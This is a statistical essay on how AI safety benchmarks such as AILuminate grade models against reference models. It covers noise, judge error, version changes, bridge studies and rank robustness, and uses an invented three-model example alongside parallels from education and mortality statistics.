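AILuminate's reference is a rule for choosing models, so the models behind it can change. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the general expectation of safety. Suppose the reference's violation rate is 4%. A model with a 5% violation rate has a ratio of 1.25 and a grade of Good. If developers then release safer small models and the reference's rate falls to 2%, the same model still violates the rules on 5% of prompts, but its ratio is now 2.5 and its grade is Fair. It would need a rate below 3% to keep its grade of Good.

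If the prompts and the judge stay the same and old models remain eligible, adding new models to the pool can lower the second-best overall score but never raise it. New categories can move the reference in either direction. If A, B and C were all accessible, the second-best score would be B's 5.0% in version 1 and C's 7.0% in version 2. All three models would then get a Good in both versions, and the grades would not show A's fall from first place to last.

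The moving reference helps purchasers, who want to know how a chatbot compares with what else is available today. Almost every new model would eventually be graded Very Good against a reference fixed in 2024. A small, downloadable reference also shows that the standard is attainable, which makes it harder for a large company to excuse a worse result.

For a developer tracking its own model, the same feature is a defect. A drop from Good to Fair can mean that the model became less safe, that the reference improved, or that the categories changed. In its FAQ, MLCommons describes Good in one place as a competitive level of safety and in another as the minimum acceptable level. A company that requires a Good rating from its suppliers could therefore reject a chatbot that has not changed.

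Benchmark makers can meet both goals by running the old and new references on the same benchmark version when they switch, and publishing both violation rates. In the example, the new reference has half the old one's rate, so multiplying a ratio of 2.5 by 0.5 recovers the old ratio of 1.25. With 12,000 prompts, rates of 4% and 2% correspond to 480 and 240 violations, which gives the conversion factor a standard error of about 8%. Readers could then see a current grade next to a ratio on the original scale. A grade alone can't be converted, because it covers a range of ratios.

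The scale also stops separating Very Good from Excellent once the reference's rate falls to 0.2%. Half of that rate is 0.1%, so every model that qualifies for Very Good also qualifies for Excellent.

### What a fixed reference cancels

Using a fixed reference model solves the problem of the reference improving, but not the problem of categories changing. With C as the permanent reference, A's ratio in version 1 of the invented benchmark is 3.0/6.0 = 0.50, which is Very Good under AILuminate's published thresholds. In version 2, it is 7.25/7.0 = 1.04, which is Good.

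Dividing by the reference works if a new version multiplies every model's violation rate by the same factor, because the factor then cancels. But from version 1 to version 2, A's rate was multiplied by 2.42, C's by 1.17, and B's by 0.90. Using C as the reference removes only a factor of 1.17 from each change, so A's ratio still about doubles. Dividing every rate in a version by the same number does not change the ranking, so A is still last in version 2.

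The choice of reference also decides which models seem to have changed.

| Reference model | A's ratio, version 1 to 2 | B's ratio, version 1 to 2 | C's ratio, version 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 to 1.00 | 1.67 to 0.62 | 2.00 to 0.97 |
| B | 0.60 to 1.61 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 1.20 to 1.56 |
| C | 0.50 to 1.04 | 0.83 to 0.64 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

C improves from Fair to Good with A as the reference, even though its violation rate went up, and drops from Good to Fair with B as the reference. Neither grade change comes from a change in C's responses.

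Ratios for single categories are more informative here. With C as the reference, A's ratios on violent crime, hate and self-harm are 0.40, 0.57 and 0.50 in both versions, and its ratio on specialised advice is 2.0. A reader can see that A is weak only on specialised advice and that its other ratios have not changed.

A change of language produced a shift of this kind in AILuminate's own results. In English, Gemma 2 9b is graded Very Good, and Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation, a filter on the model's responses, is graded Good. In the French results from MLCommons, Gemma is graded Good and the moderated Mistral Very Good. Gemma therefore had the lower violation rate in English and the higher one in French, and no choice of reference could have kept the two in the same order. The cause may be the models, the filter, the French prompts or the judge's handling of French.

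### Noise in the ratio

A ratio of two violation rates has sampling error from both. If violations are rare and independent, the relative standard error of a violation rate is about 1/√*x*, where *x* is the number of violations. If a reference has 60 violations in AILuminate's 12,000 English prompts, the relative standard error of its rate is 13%. At the same rate, a single category of 1,000 prompts would have 5 violations and a relative standard error of about 45%.

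For a model with *x* violations and a reference with *r*, the relative standard error of the ratio is roughly

√(1/*x* + 1/*r*).

A model with twice the reference's violation rate should get a grade of Fair. If it has 120 violations overall and the reference has 60, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 2.7, almost exactly the Fair band. If it has 10 violations in one category and the reference has 5, the interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.8, which includes Good, Fair and Poor. A grade for a single category is therefore weak evidence when the reference rarely violates the rules in that category.

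In the invented benchmark, 1,000 prompts per category would give A 120 violations and C 240 in version 1. The interval for A's ratio of 0.50 is then about 0.40 to 0.62. Since 0.50 is the boundary between Good and Very Good, A would get a Good in about half of all repetitions. Chance could therefore easily explain the change of grade between versions, but not the change in ratio from 0.50 to 1.04.

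Unlike other noise, error in the reference affects every model's score. If the reference has 8 violations in a category in one test and 5 in the next by chance, the ratio of a model with 10 violations in both tests rises from 1.25 to 2.0. Every other model's ratio in that category also rises by 60%, so all the models seem to have become less safe.

AILuminate's rule also adds a small bias. Suppose the two models behind the reference are equally safe, and each is expected to produce 5 violations per 1,000 prompts. The higher of the two counts will average about 6.2, which makes the category's reference about 25% too high and the grades too generous. Picking the best two models by their scores lowers the overall reference, because some of them will have scored well by luck. Makers could avoid this second bias by choosing the reference models on one set of prompts and measuring them on another.

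### Errors that the judge makes for everyone

Ghosh and colleagues consider the judge the largest source of error in AILuminate's scores. They designed it to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags acceptable responses. They argue that this matters much less for grades than for violation rates, because the reference system's score contains the same bias.

That is true of missed violations. If the judge overlooks a fifth of them for every model, true rates of 2% and 1% become 1.6% and 0.8%, and the ratio stays at 2. False alarms behave differently, because they add to the rate instead of multiplying it:

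measured rate = (true rate × share of violations caught) + (share of safe responses × false-alarm rate).

Suppose the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 3% of safe responses. The true rates of 2% and 1% are then measured as 4.94% and 3.97%. Their ratio is 1.24, so a model that should be graded Fair is graded Good. False alarms pull all ratios towards 1, and the effect is largest for the safest models because they have few real violations. Since AILuminate's judge leans towards false alarms, the argument covers missed violations, which MLCommons worked hardest to reduce, but not the false alarms it accepted in exchange.

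Subtraction works better here, because the difference between the two measured rates is 0.97 points, close to the true 1.0. When Zhang and colleagues changed the judge in their multilingual study, the measured rates of GPT-4o mini and a Grok model both rose by 3 to 4 points. With GPT-4o mini as the reference, Grok's ratio would have fallen from 4.4 to 3.4, while the difference would have moved only from 22.2 to 23.0 points. Benchmark developers who expect to replace their judge have good reason to publish both the ratio and the difference.

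Even a perfect correction for the average false-alarm rate would leave errors that vary by model. A judge may flag one model's cautious, detailed refusals more often than another's short ones, and comparison with a reference model can't remove a bias that doesn't also affect the reference. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band around a single result can span several grades.

### Keeping the reference the same

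A fixed reference has to remain available and unchanged for years. Hosted models are poor candidates because they run on their developer's servers, and the developer can withdraw them or change them without renaming them. MLCommons' FAQ defines the system it tests as the whole path from prompt to response, including filters, standing instructions and randomness settings, and treats any change that affects this path as a new system. By that definition, updating a hosted model creates a new reference, even if the name stays the same, and ratios computed after the update are on a different scale from earlier ones.

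Downloadable weights solve most of this, provided the benchmark's makers run their own copy and also keep the software and settings, which affect the model's behaviour too. The English results include a version of Llama 3.1 8b labelled FP8, which stores its numbers at reduced precision, and Phi 3.5 Mini, a small downloadable model that MLCommons reached through a hosted service. Ghosh and colleagues point out that such services can add safeguards.

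A frozen reference model also becomes outdated as newer models improve. If the reference has a violation rate of 6% and two newer models have rates of 0.3% and 1.5%, their ratios to the reference are 0.05 and 0.25. Both get a grade of Very Good despite the fivefold difference, so the ratios stay useful for longer than the grades.

Small models make convenient references, but they may have unusual strengths and weaknesses. For example, a small model may have memorised few protected texts, so its violation rate on copyright would be low. Larger models would then look worse in that category than they would against a reference their own size. If a category like this enters the benchmark, every large model's ratio rises.

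### Several references instead of one

A panel of references reduces the influence of any one model's peculiarities. If the invented benchmark used the average of B and C, A's ratio would move from 0.55 to 1.26, between the results for B and C alone. Panels also reduce noise. Five references with 5 violations each have 25 in total, which lowers the relative standard error from 45% to 20% if their errors are independent. In practice the gain is smaller, because all five answer the same prompts.

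The tool garak, which probes language models for weaknesses, already works this way. garak's *Calibration* describes a "bag" of models that covers three size classes, from 1 billion parameters to over 100 billion, with at most two models from any provider and a preference for open weights. For each test, garak calculates the mean and standard deviation of the bag's pass rates, then gives the model under test a Z-score:

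Z = (model's pass rate − bag's mean pass rate) / (bag's standard deviation).

A score above +1 means the model did much better than average, and a score below −1 means it did much worse. garak sets a minimum standard deviation because the formula would divide by zero if every model in the bag got the same score.

With a fixed bag, a Z-score amounts to the linear equating described earlier, since both measure how many standard deviations a model is from the mean of a common group. It has the same weakness when categories change. If the bag consisted of A, B and C, A's Z-score would fall from +1.3 in version 1 to −0.8 in version 2.

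The developers of garak face the same conflict as MLCommons. They want recent models in their reference panel because older ones can give uncompetitive results, but they note that frequent updates make runs hard to compare. This conflict is easier to manage with a panel than with a single reference model, because developers can replace one model at a time and run the outgoing model alongside its successor, so most of the panel stays the same at each step.

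MLCommons' draft jailbreak benchmark tests models with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. According to MLCommons' benchmark page, it compares each model with itself, measuring how far its safety falls from its ordinary level when it is under attack. This cancels any weakness that raises the ordinary and under-attack scores equally, even one specific to a single model, such as model A's weakness on specialised advice. But a model with a small drop in safety may have started from a poor level. A model whose rate of harmful responses rises from 20% to 22% under attack has a smaller drop than one that goes from 3% to 8%, but it is still far more likely to produce harmful content.

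## Separate results for each version, and bridge studies that connect them

When harm categories change, benchmark makers can leave scores unconverted and publish each version's results separately. Dividing scores by a reference model's violation rate cannot undo the change, because the change affects each model differently. Benchmark makers can also run a bridge study, which evaluates the same models or responses under both versions to measure how much difference the revision made. Safety benchmark makers have published little work of this kind, so much of the evidence comes from other AI benchmarks, school tests and death statistics.

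### AILuminate since version 0.5

In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues describe the benchmark's first version, released that April, as a proof of concept. They tested more than a dozen openly available models, withheld the models' names, and warned against using the results to assess safety. Version 1.0 followed in December, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

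| | Version 0.5 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 13, of which 7 had tests | 12, all with tests |
| Prompts | 43,090, built from templates | 24,000, from three outside suppliers |
| Access to prompts | All public | Half for practice, half confidential |
| Published results | Models anonymous | Models named |

Version 1.0 also used a new judge, so a change in a model's violation rate could have come from the categories, the prompts or the judge. Version 0.5 tested only seven categories, so several of the twelve in version 1.0 had no earlier result to compare with.

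Ghosh and colleagues say that version 1.0 builds on feedback from version 0.5, but they neither rerun the earlier models nor provide a table for converting scores. Readers can't make a conversion table from the published results because the earlier models are anonymous. These omissions are reasonable because version 0.5 was a trial that nobody was supposed to rely on. Researchers could still do a bridge study by running the public version 0.5 prompts and the version 1.0 practice prompts on the same downloadable models, although newer models may have been trained on the version 0.5 prompts.

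MLCommons' rules for later versions are stricter. Anyone who publishes a result must give the version number and state prominently that scores from retired versions are out of date and unfit for judging a model's safety. Developers may still run a retired version internally, but they may publish its new scores only in scientific papers that also report the newest version. These rules protect purchasers from outdated grades, but the old results are still needed to track changes in AI safety over time, which Vidgen and colleagues listed among the project's long-term goals. The exception for scientific papers helps, because a paper that reports both versions for the same models contains a small bridge study.

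Since version 1.0, MLCommons has added languages and new kinds of tests but kept the same 12 categories. Version 1.1 added more than 24,000 French prompts in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists safety tests in English, French and Chinese and jailbreak tests in English, with 109 models tested in total.

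The categories may change. Ghosh and colleagues expect to add more contextual hazards, and MLCommons has supported a study of bias as a possible new category. Ghosh and colleagues are also considering grading each violation by the harm in the response instead of the category of the prompt. That would change what all 12 category scores mean, even if the category names and definitions stayed the same.

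Version numbers don't always identify a test. MLCommons has used "v0.5" for the English test of April 2024, a demonstration in Simplified Chinese, and a draft of its jailbreak benchmark. The French tests were released as version 1.1, but the page with the French results is labeled v1.0 and describes the test as English. A purchaser who reads that a chatbot did well on "AILuminate v0.5" would have to ask which test the supplier meant.

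### How other benchmarks recorded their revisions

SORRY-Bench could drop its impersonation category without a bridge study. Revisions that change prompts or marking rules require more work, and three benchmarks that don't test harmful requests handle such revisions in different ways.

*AusClinBench* (2026) tests whether models' answers agree with current Australian clinical policy, and has a public table of six releases. Under its rules, a score is comparable only with scores from the same version or from a later one that only added models. When its makers changed the format of nine items, they reran all 25 models on those items. They later corrected an answer key and, because they had stored the models' replies, could rescore them without rerunning any models.

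*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version of WorkBench, a test of AI agents on office tasks, and 57% on the corrected version. The corrections changed the wording or the correct answer of 56 tasks, about 8% of the total. Including changes to the data and grading, about 14% of tasks were affected. Because the model stayed the same, the eight-point rise reflects the corrections, and readers should allow for them when comparing a 2026 score with one from 2024.

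The allowance might be different for another model. If the corrections added 8 points to every score, a model that had scored 90% would now score 98%. If they multiplied every score by 57/49, the same model would score 105%, which is impossible. GPT-4's two scores cannot show which rule is more accurate for weaker or stronger models.

*ALE-Bench* (2025), a coding benchmark, compared 73 results on its full version with the matching results on a shorter one. The scores correlated at 0.92, but the slope of the line relating them was about 0.7, partly because the short version deliberately includes harder problems. Kendall's tau was 0.70, so about one in seven pairs of results changed order between versions. *ALE-Bench* advises against comparing scores across the two versions. The sample also included far fewer than 73 models, because 66 of the results came from 22 models that each used three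 programming languages.

### A reading test and a change in death statistics

The fall in American reading scores in 1986, the earlier example of small changes adding up, also led to a bridge study. In 1988, researchers at NAEP, the national survey of pupils, tested two random samples, one with procedures close to those of 1984 and the other with procedures close to those of 1986. The difference between the samples' scores estimated the effect of the change in procedures. Beaton and Zwick (1990) used this estimate in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* to correct the 1986 results.

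The bridge required new national samples and came two years after the results it was meant to explain. Beaton and Zwick advised that anyone who wants to measure change should not change the measure. NAEP afterwards ran two assessments, a long-term one with nearly fixed procedures and a main one that could follow changes in teaching. A safety benchmark could likewise keep a small, unchanged edition for tracking models over time alongside a current edition for buyers. However, the unchanged edition would become outdated, and newer models may pass almost all of it.

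American death statistics provide a closer parallel to a new set of harm categories. In 1999, the United States switched from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which changed both the list of causes and the rules for choosing the underlying cause of a death. To measure the effect, the National Center for Health Statistics coded about 1.85 million death certificates from 1996 under both revisions. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) published the first results in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10*. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

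comparability ratio = (deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10) / (deaths assigned to it under ICD-9).

Multiplying the 1998 count for a cause by its ratio estimates what that count would have been under the new rules.

| Cause | Ratio | 1998 deaths, ICD-9 | 1999 deaths, ICD-10 | Apparent change | Change after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.698 | 91,871 | 63,730 | −31% | −1% |
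| Alzheimer's disease | 1.554 | 22,725 | 44,536 | +96% | +26% |
| Heart disease | 0.986 | 724,859 | 725,192 | 0% | +1.5% |

Almost all of the fall in deaths from influenza and pneumonia came from the new rules, under which coders more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness. Most of the rise in Alzheimer's deaths also came from the new classification, but a substantial rise remained after conversion. Without the bridge study, nobody could have separated the effect of the new classification from real changes in deaths.

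A comparability ratio is an average over one year's deaths, and the ratios differed between age groups, so they suit national totals better than small groups with an unusual mix of cases. The equivalent of a national total for a safety benchmark is the average of all tested models, but most readers want to know about one model.

### Marking the same responses under two definitions

A benchmark's makers can use double coding when they redefine a harm category. Suppose the makers of the invented benchmark had kept their hate prompts but broadened their definition of hate. They would collect one set of responses from each model and have the judge mark it twice, once under each definition.

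| Model | Hate, old definition | Hate, new definition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 8% | 2.0 |
| B | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |

No single factor can convert both models' old rates to the new definition. The two rates sum to 9 points under the old definition and 14 under the new one, a ratio of 1.56. Multiplying the old rates by that ratio would give A 6.2% and B 7.8%, which keeps A ahead. But B is ahead when the responses are scored under the new definition. A common factor would hide this reversal, the most important effect of the revision.

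Marking the same responses twice also removes much of the noise. With 1,000 hate prompts, A's violations rise from 40 to 80 and B's from 50 to 60. If every response that broke the old rule also breaks the new one, the 95% interval is about 1.6 to 2.5 for A's ratio and 1.07 to 1.34 for B's. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the makers had collected fresh responses for the second marking, the intervals would be about 1.4 to 2.9 and 0.8 to 1.7, which overlap, and the evidence would be much weaker.

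The totals can hide changes in both directions. A's rise from 40 to 80 could mean that the new definition added 40 violations, or that it added 70 and removed 30. A bridge study should therefore report how many responses count as violations under both definitions, only the old one, and only the new one. If the new definition removes many violations, it probably covers different behaviour rather than more, and even a separate ratio for each model would be hard to interpret.

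MLCommons is in a good position to do this because, according to its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it keeps the responses it collects and uses them for purposes such as checking the judge. Outsiders can't do this because the official responses are not public. Vidgen and colleagues also withheld the version 0.5 responses, since some might have helped people cause harm.

The ratio measured by double marking may understate how much the broader definition matters, because the prompts were written for the old definition and may rarely provoke the kinds of hate that the new one adds. Double marking also requires the same judge in both rounds. If the judge changes along with the definition, the makers can separate the two effects by having each judge mark the responses under each definition.

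### Seven systems on both versions of METR's time horizons

When a benchmark's prompts change, models must generate new responses, and how much a bridge study can show depends on how many models take both versions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR replaced Time Horizon 1.0 with version 1.1, and seven systems had results on both.

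Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, fitted a line to those seven pairs on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 would mean the new version multiplied every horizon by the same factor. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. On that estimate, if one system's horizon is four times another's on version 1.0, it is about 5.3 times the other's on version 1.1. Dropping any one of the seven systems left the slope between 1.126 and 1.275, so no single system accounts for the result.

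The interval becomes a serious problem outside the range of the seven systems. If a newer system had 16 times the panel's average horizon on the old version, the interval would put it anywhere from 17 to 47 times the average on the new one. That range covers only the uncertainty in the slope. Costa also treated the old results as exact, but they contain error, and ignoring it tends to make a fitted slope too low.

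The choice of scale can matter as much as the number of systems. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, the multiple-choice test mentioned earlier, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 on plain percentages, 1.98 on logarithms of the percentages, and 0.98 on log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. Depending on the scale, an analyst could therefore conclude that the revision shifted all scores by about the same amount or that it stretched the gaps between them. Analysts of safety benchmarks face a similar choice between ratios and differences of violation rates.

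Costa estimates that these two panels had an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 0.25. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take 31 systems for the METR link and 23 for MMLU, assuming the same noise and spread of scores. MLCommons' English results cover 15 systems and its French results three, so at most three systems could appear in both, fewer than in either panel.

For this reason, Costa recommends a designed anchor panel. Benchmark makers would choose shared systems or items in advance, spread them across the range of old scores and across model families, and record the uncertainty on both versions. The spread matters because the standard error of a slope is roughly

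(noise around the line) / (spread of old scores × √number of systems).

Doubling the spread of scores improves precision as much as testing four times as many systems. The panel for a safety benchmark should therefore include some models that break the rules often, even if no buyer would consider them. Costa's paper is a single-author preprint based on sets of seven and six systems, and its sample sizes are illustrative. But the formula applies to any bridge of this kind.

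### What a versioned report contains

Together, these cases suggest five parts for a benchmark report that readers can follow across revisions:

1. **A version label on every score.** It names the taxonomy version, prompt set, judge, language and test date, because each of them can change separately.
2. **An overlap period.** For a fixed time after a revision, the makers run the old version on current models as well as the new one. They also run the new version on older models that are still available.
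3. **A shared-category subscore.** This is the average violation rate over the categories that both versions contain with the same rule, comparable prompts and the same judge.
4. **A crosswalk.** This table shows what happened to each old category and which scores readers can compare.
5. **A visible break in every chart.** Where no bridge exists, the makers draw two separate lines.

For the move from version 1 to version 2 of the invented benchmark, the crosswalk would be short:

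| Version 1 | Version 2 | What changed | Valid comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | Violent crime | Nothing | Across versions |
| Hate | Hate | Nothing | Across versions |
| Self-harm | Self-harm | Nothing | Across versions |
| Sexual content | None | Dropped | Within version 1 |
| None | Specialised advice | Added | Within version 2 |

If the makers had also redefined hate, that row would give each model's rate under both definitions, with a warning against converting between them by a common factor. The shared-category subscore would then exclude hate, unless the makers marked all the responses under one definition.

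Suppose A's developer releases an update after the revision. Its violation rates on version 2 are 1% for violent crime, 3% for hate, 2% for self-harm and 12% for specialised advice, or 4.5% overall. The update is safer than the old A in every category of version 2. The old A's overall rate on version 2 was 7.25% in the overlap results, and the shared-category subscore fell from 3.0% to 2.0% with the update. Plotting overall scores from both versions on one line would make the update look less safe, because A's rate would rise from 3.0% on version 1 to 4.5% on version 2.

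The subscore leaves out specialised advice, where A is weakest, so using it as the headline score would make A look safer than it is. It also covers fewer categories with each revision. If a benchmark with 12 categories replaced one of its original categories every year, only seven of the original 12 would remain after five years. The makers could instead calculate a new subscore for each pair of consecutive versions, but linking these into one series would accumulate their errors.

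Readers need violation rates by category to calculate a subscore themselves. AILuminate publishes a grade for each category instead, which is too coarse.

### What a bridge costs

A complete bridge study of a large benchmark takes a lot of computation. AILuminate has 12,000 official prompts per language, so testing 20 models on an old version requires 240,000 responses, and the judge's models have to mark each one. If only one category is new, running 20 older models on its 1,000 prompts takes 20,000 responses, and the makers can reuse the stored results for the other categories. However, a hosted model may have changed since its first test. Rerunning a random sample of the old prompts would show whether it had.

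Scoring models on both versions has drawbacks besides the expense. The benchmark's makers have to keep the old judge working, which may be impossible if it includes a model that its developer has withdrawn. Every extra run on a hosted model exposes confidential prompts again. Developers can also advertise whichever set of scores looks better. MLCommons reduces that risk by requiring scientific papers that report results from a retired version to also report results from the newest one. Limiting how long both versions are scored would reduce it further.

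Some breaks between versions aren't worth a bridge study. Version 0.5 of AILuminate was a trial with anonymous results, and a conversion table would have implied that its scores were more authoritative than its makers claimed. A bridge study also isn't worthwhile when the old judge made serious errors, because even a precise conversion would rely on inaccurate scores. In these cases, the makers can explain the break and start a new series, as long as they don't plot the old and new scores as one continuous line.

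A bridge study is most worthwhile when people already use the old scores to make decisions or measure progress, but even then it depends on developers taking part. Stanford HAI found that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that no standardised data exists for tracking fairness, privacy and explainability over time. A benchmark maker who wants an overlap period would do well to choose mostly downloadable models for the panel, which the maker can run without anyone's permission, and to store their responses from the first day.

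## How to measure whether a ranking survives a different set of categories

Bridge studies need two versions of a benchmark and models tested on both. A benchmark maker with only one version can still check how much its ranking depends on the harm categories by changing the categories or their weights and ranking the models again using existing results. This shows whether the safest model would still be the safest on a somewhat different list of harms.

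### Five ways to redo a ranking

The simplest check is to leave out each category in turn and average the rest. In version 2 of the invented benchmark, leaving out specialised advice restores the order A, B, C, while leaving out any other category keeps the order B, C, A. This check shows whether the ranking depends on a single category, and it requires no assumptions about where the categories came from. It can miss a dependence on two similar categories. If the makers had split specialised advice into two halves with the same rates, A would come last in all five runs, because at least one half would always remain.

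The makers can also rank the models on every non-empty subset of the categories. A benchmark with *k* categories has 2ᵏ − 1 such subsets, which is 15 for the invented benchmark and 4,095 for AILuminate's 12 categories. SORRY-Bench's 44 categories have about 17.6 trillion, so its makers would have to pick subsets at random. In version 2 of the invented benchmark, model A ranks first in the 7 subsets without specialised advice and last in the 8 that include it. This method suits purchasers who ignore harms that don't concern them, but it gives a single category as much weight as the full list, and few purchasers care about only one harm.

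A third method, the bootstrap, draws as many categories as the benchmark has, with replacement, so some can count more than once and others not at all. A ranks first if none of the four draws is specialised advice, which has a probability of (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, and last otherwise. Specialised advice comes up exactly once in 42% of samples, and A then trails C by only a quarter of a point. The bootstrap treats the benchmark's categories as a random sample from a larger population of possible categories, and estimates how much the ranking would vary between benchmarks built from other such samples.

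Varying the weights keeps all the categories but changes how much each one counts. One option is to draw the weights at random, with every mix equally likely. With *k* categories, the chance that a given category gets a weight below *x* is 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵏ⁻¹. Using the thresholds found earlier, A is first in 19% of mixes, where specialised advice has less than one-fifteenth of the weight, and last in 46%, where it has more than three-thirteenths. Many of these mixes are unreasonable, such as one that gives self-harm 90%. Seth and McGillivray instead start from an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component. If a committee allowed each category between 15% and 35%, A could not be first. It would be second if specialised advice had less than 23% of the weight and last if it had more.

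Finally, the makers can resample prompts within fixed categories, drawing a new set from each category with replacement and rescoring every model on it. This shows whether other prompts of the same kind would have changed the ranking, assuming the prompts in each category are a random sample of those that could have been there. With 1,000 prompts per category, A has 290 violations in version 2 and C has 280. If the two models' violations are independent, A and C swap places in about a third of draws, while B practically always stays first.

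| Procedure, applied to version 2 | A first | A second | A last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out one category | 25.0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| All 15 subsets | 46.7% | 0% | 53.3% |
| Four draws with replacement | 31.6% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Random weights | 18.7% | 35.8% | 45.5% |
| Resampled prompts | 0% | about 33% | about 67% |

A's share of first places ranges from 0% to 47%, although the responses are the same throughout. Each figure is how often A wins under one procedure, not the probability that A is the safest model, so it means little unless the makers name the procedure next to it.

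### Leads that no weights can reverse

Composite indices, which rank countries by a weighted average of several measures, have the same problem. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) proposed two kinds of analysis for them in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators*. Uncertainty analysis estimates how much the choices behind an index can change the ranks, and sensitivity analysis estimates how much each choice contributes to that change. Safety benchmark developers could vary the category list, weights, prompts and judge in the same way to see which affects the ranking most.

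Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) proved in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* that a comparison holds under any weights exactly when the leader does at least as well as its rival on every component. In version 2, B has a lower violation rate than C in all four categories, so no choice of weights can put C ahead. Such a lead also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If a judge reported all hate rates too high but kept the models in the right order on hate, B would still be ahead of C under any weights.

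For all other comparisons, Foster and colleagues measure robustness on a scale from 0 to 1:

r* = Δ₀ / (Δ₀ + Δₘ).

Δ₀ is the leader's advantage under the chosen weights, and Δₘ is the trailing model's largest advantage in any single category. If the makers blend their weights with any other set, the order holds as long as the other set makes up no more than r* of the blend.

| Comparison in version 2 | Δ₀ | Δₘ | r* |
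|---|---|---|---|
| B ahead of C | 2.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B ahead of A | 2.75 | 1 | 0.73 |
| C ahead of A | 0.25 | 3 | 0.08 |

Leads of the same size can differ greatly in robustness. In the 2004 Human Development Index, a United Nations ranking based on health, education and income, Australia led Sweden by about 0.006 and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead of Sweden on all three measures, so r* was 1 for that pair. Canada did better than Ireland on health, which lowered r* to 0.14 for the second pair.

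Among all 177 countries, 69.8% of comparisons held under any weights, but only 4 of the 45 comparisons among the top ten did. The share also falls as the number of components grows, from 47.4% for an environmental index with two components to 1.5% for a version with ten. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2013), in *Composite Indices*, link the share of robust comparisons to how closely the components are associated. A safety benchmark with 12 categories, closely matched leaders and several distinct kinds of refusal should therefore have few comparisons that hold under any weights.

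Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators* (Saltelli, 2011) reports large gaps in most indices between the weights their makers declare and the components' actual importance. Each category in version 2 has a weight of 25%, but across the three models the overall score correlates at 0.78 with specialised advice and at 0.11 with each of the other categories. Specialised advice has the most influence because the models differ most on it.

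### Why no resample predicts A's fall

In version 1, A has the lowest violation rate in every category. It therefore ranks first in every subset, every draw of categories and every mix of weights, and r* is 1 against both B and C. With 1,000 prompts per category, it also ranks first in practically every resample of prompts. The order of B and C is less secure. B is ahead in 11 of the 15 subsets, tied in 3 and behind in 1, the subset with only sexual content. In version 2, however, B stays ahead of C and A drops to last place.

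All five procedures reuse existing results, none of which concerns specialised advice. The makers can't learn how A behaves on prompts that nobody has written, however many resamples they draw.

Evaluators can calculate how much worse than a rival the leader would have to do in a new category to lose its place. If a benchmark with *k* equally weighted categories adds one of the same weight, the leader falls behind a rival when its rate in the new category exceeds the rival's by more than *k* times its current lead. In version 1, which has four categories, A leads B by 2 points and C by 3. A would therefore fall behind B if its rate in an added category were more than 8 points above B's, and behind C if its rate were more than 12 points above C's.

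On specialised advice, A's rate is 14 points above B's and 10 points above C's. If the makers had added this category and kept sexual content, A would have dropped only to second place, with 6.4% against 5.2% for B and 6.8% for C. Because they replaced sexual content, A's rate on specialised advice could be at most 3 points above B's and 9 points above C's without A falling behind them. A exceeded both limits and dropped to third.

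The calculation doesn't show how likely such a category is to appear, but gaps on other benchmarks can help in judging this. On SORRY-Bench, most models readily gave legal advice while one refused every request for it, so a gap of 8 points would not be surprising.

### Rank intervals from pairwise comparisons

A ranking can show how uncertain a model's place is by giving a rank interval, the range of places the model could hold. Rankings usually give only a single place. In the 1990s, the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter argued that league tables of schools and hospitals should show this uncertainty. According to THIS Institute, a health research centre in Cambridge, composite measures of health-care quality still tend to omit it.

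Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build these intervals from comparisons between pairs of models:

1. For every pair, test whether the first model is better than the second, and whether the second is better than the first.
2. Correct for the number of tests. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with the error limit divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the limit divided by one fewer, and so on, until a test fails.
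3. A model's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of models that are significantly better.
4. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

With 1,000 prompts per category and independent violations, B is significantly safer than A and C in version 2, but A and C are not significantly different. So B's rank interval contains only rank 1, and A and C both have the interval 2–3.

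This result concerns new prompts in the same four categories. To cover new categories, the tests have to treat each category as one observation. B's advantage over C is 2, 2, 2 and 4 points, which is consistent enough to be significant with only four observations (p ≈ 0.008). Its advantage over A is −1, −1, −1 and 14 points, which is not significant. The rank intervals are now 1–2 for B, 2–3 for C and 1–3 for A. A significance test on four numbers is crude, especially when one is much larger than the rest, but it reflects how little can be inferred about a fifth category from four. Applied to version 1, even this more cautious method gives A an interval of 1–2, so it fails to anticipate A's fall.

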